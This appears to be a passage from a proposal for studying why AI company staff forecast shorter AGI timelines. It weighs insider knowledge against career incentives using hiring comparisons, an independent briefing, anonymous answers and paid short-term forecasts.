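| Applicants who were narrowly hired and narrowly rejected, later on | The whole effect of the job, including shares, knowledge and colleagues |

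Suppose getting the job shortened timelines by two years, and the briefing alone shortened outsiders' timelines by a year and a half but barely changed those of people already inside companies. Most of the job's effect would then probably come from knowledge. If the briefing had no effect on anyone's timelines, but company staff gave much earlier dates under their own names than anonymously, incentives would be the better explanation.

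Anonymity would not reveal every incentive effect, because someone who has gradually persuaded herself of a convenient view will give the same answer in private. To detect this, the researchers could offer a random half of the participants a large payment for accurate forecasts of events within the next year, such as scores on new tests. If the payment improved the accuracy of company staff more than that of academics, some of the staff's usual confidence was probably convenient rather than well founded. The conclusion would apply directly to short-term forecasts, and only by extension to forecasts of AGI.

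The briefing would be the hardest part, because it needs the cooperation of the companies whose staff are being studied. A company that chose which results to show could influence how far the forecasts moved. An independent organisation would therefore have to choose the material, and the companies would have to show it their failed experiments as well as their successful ones.
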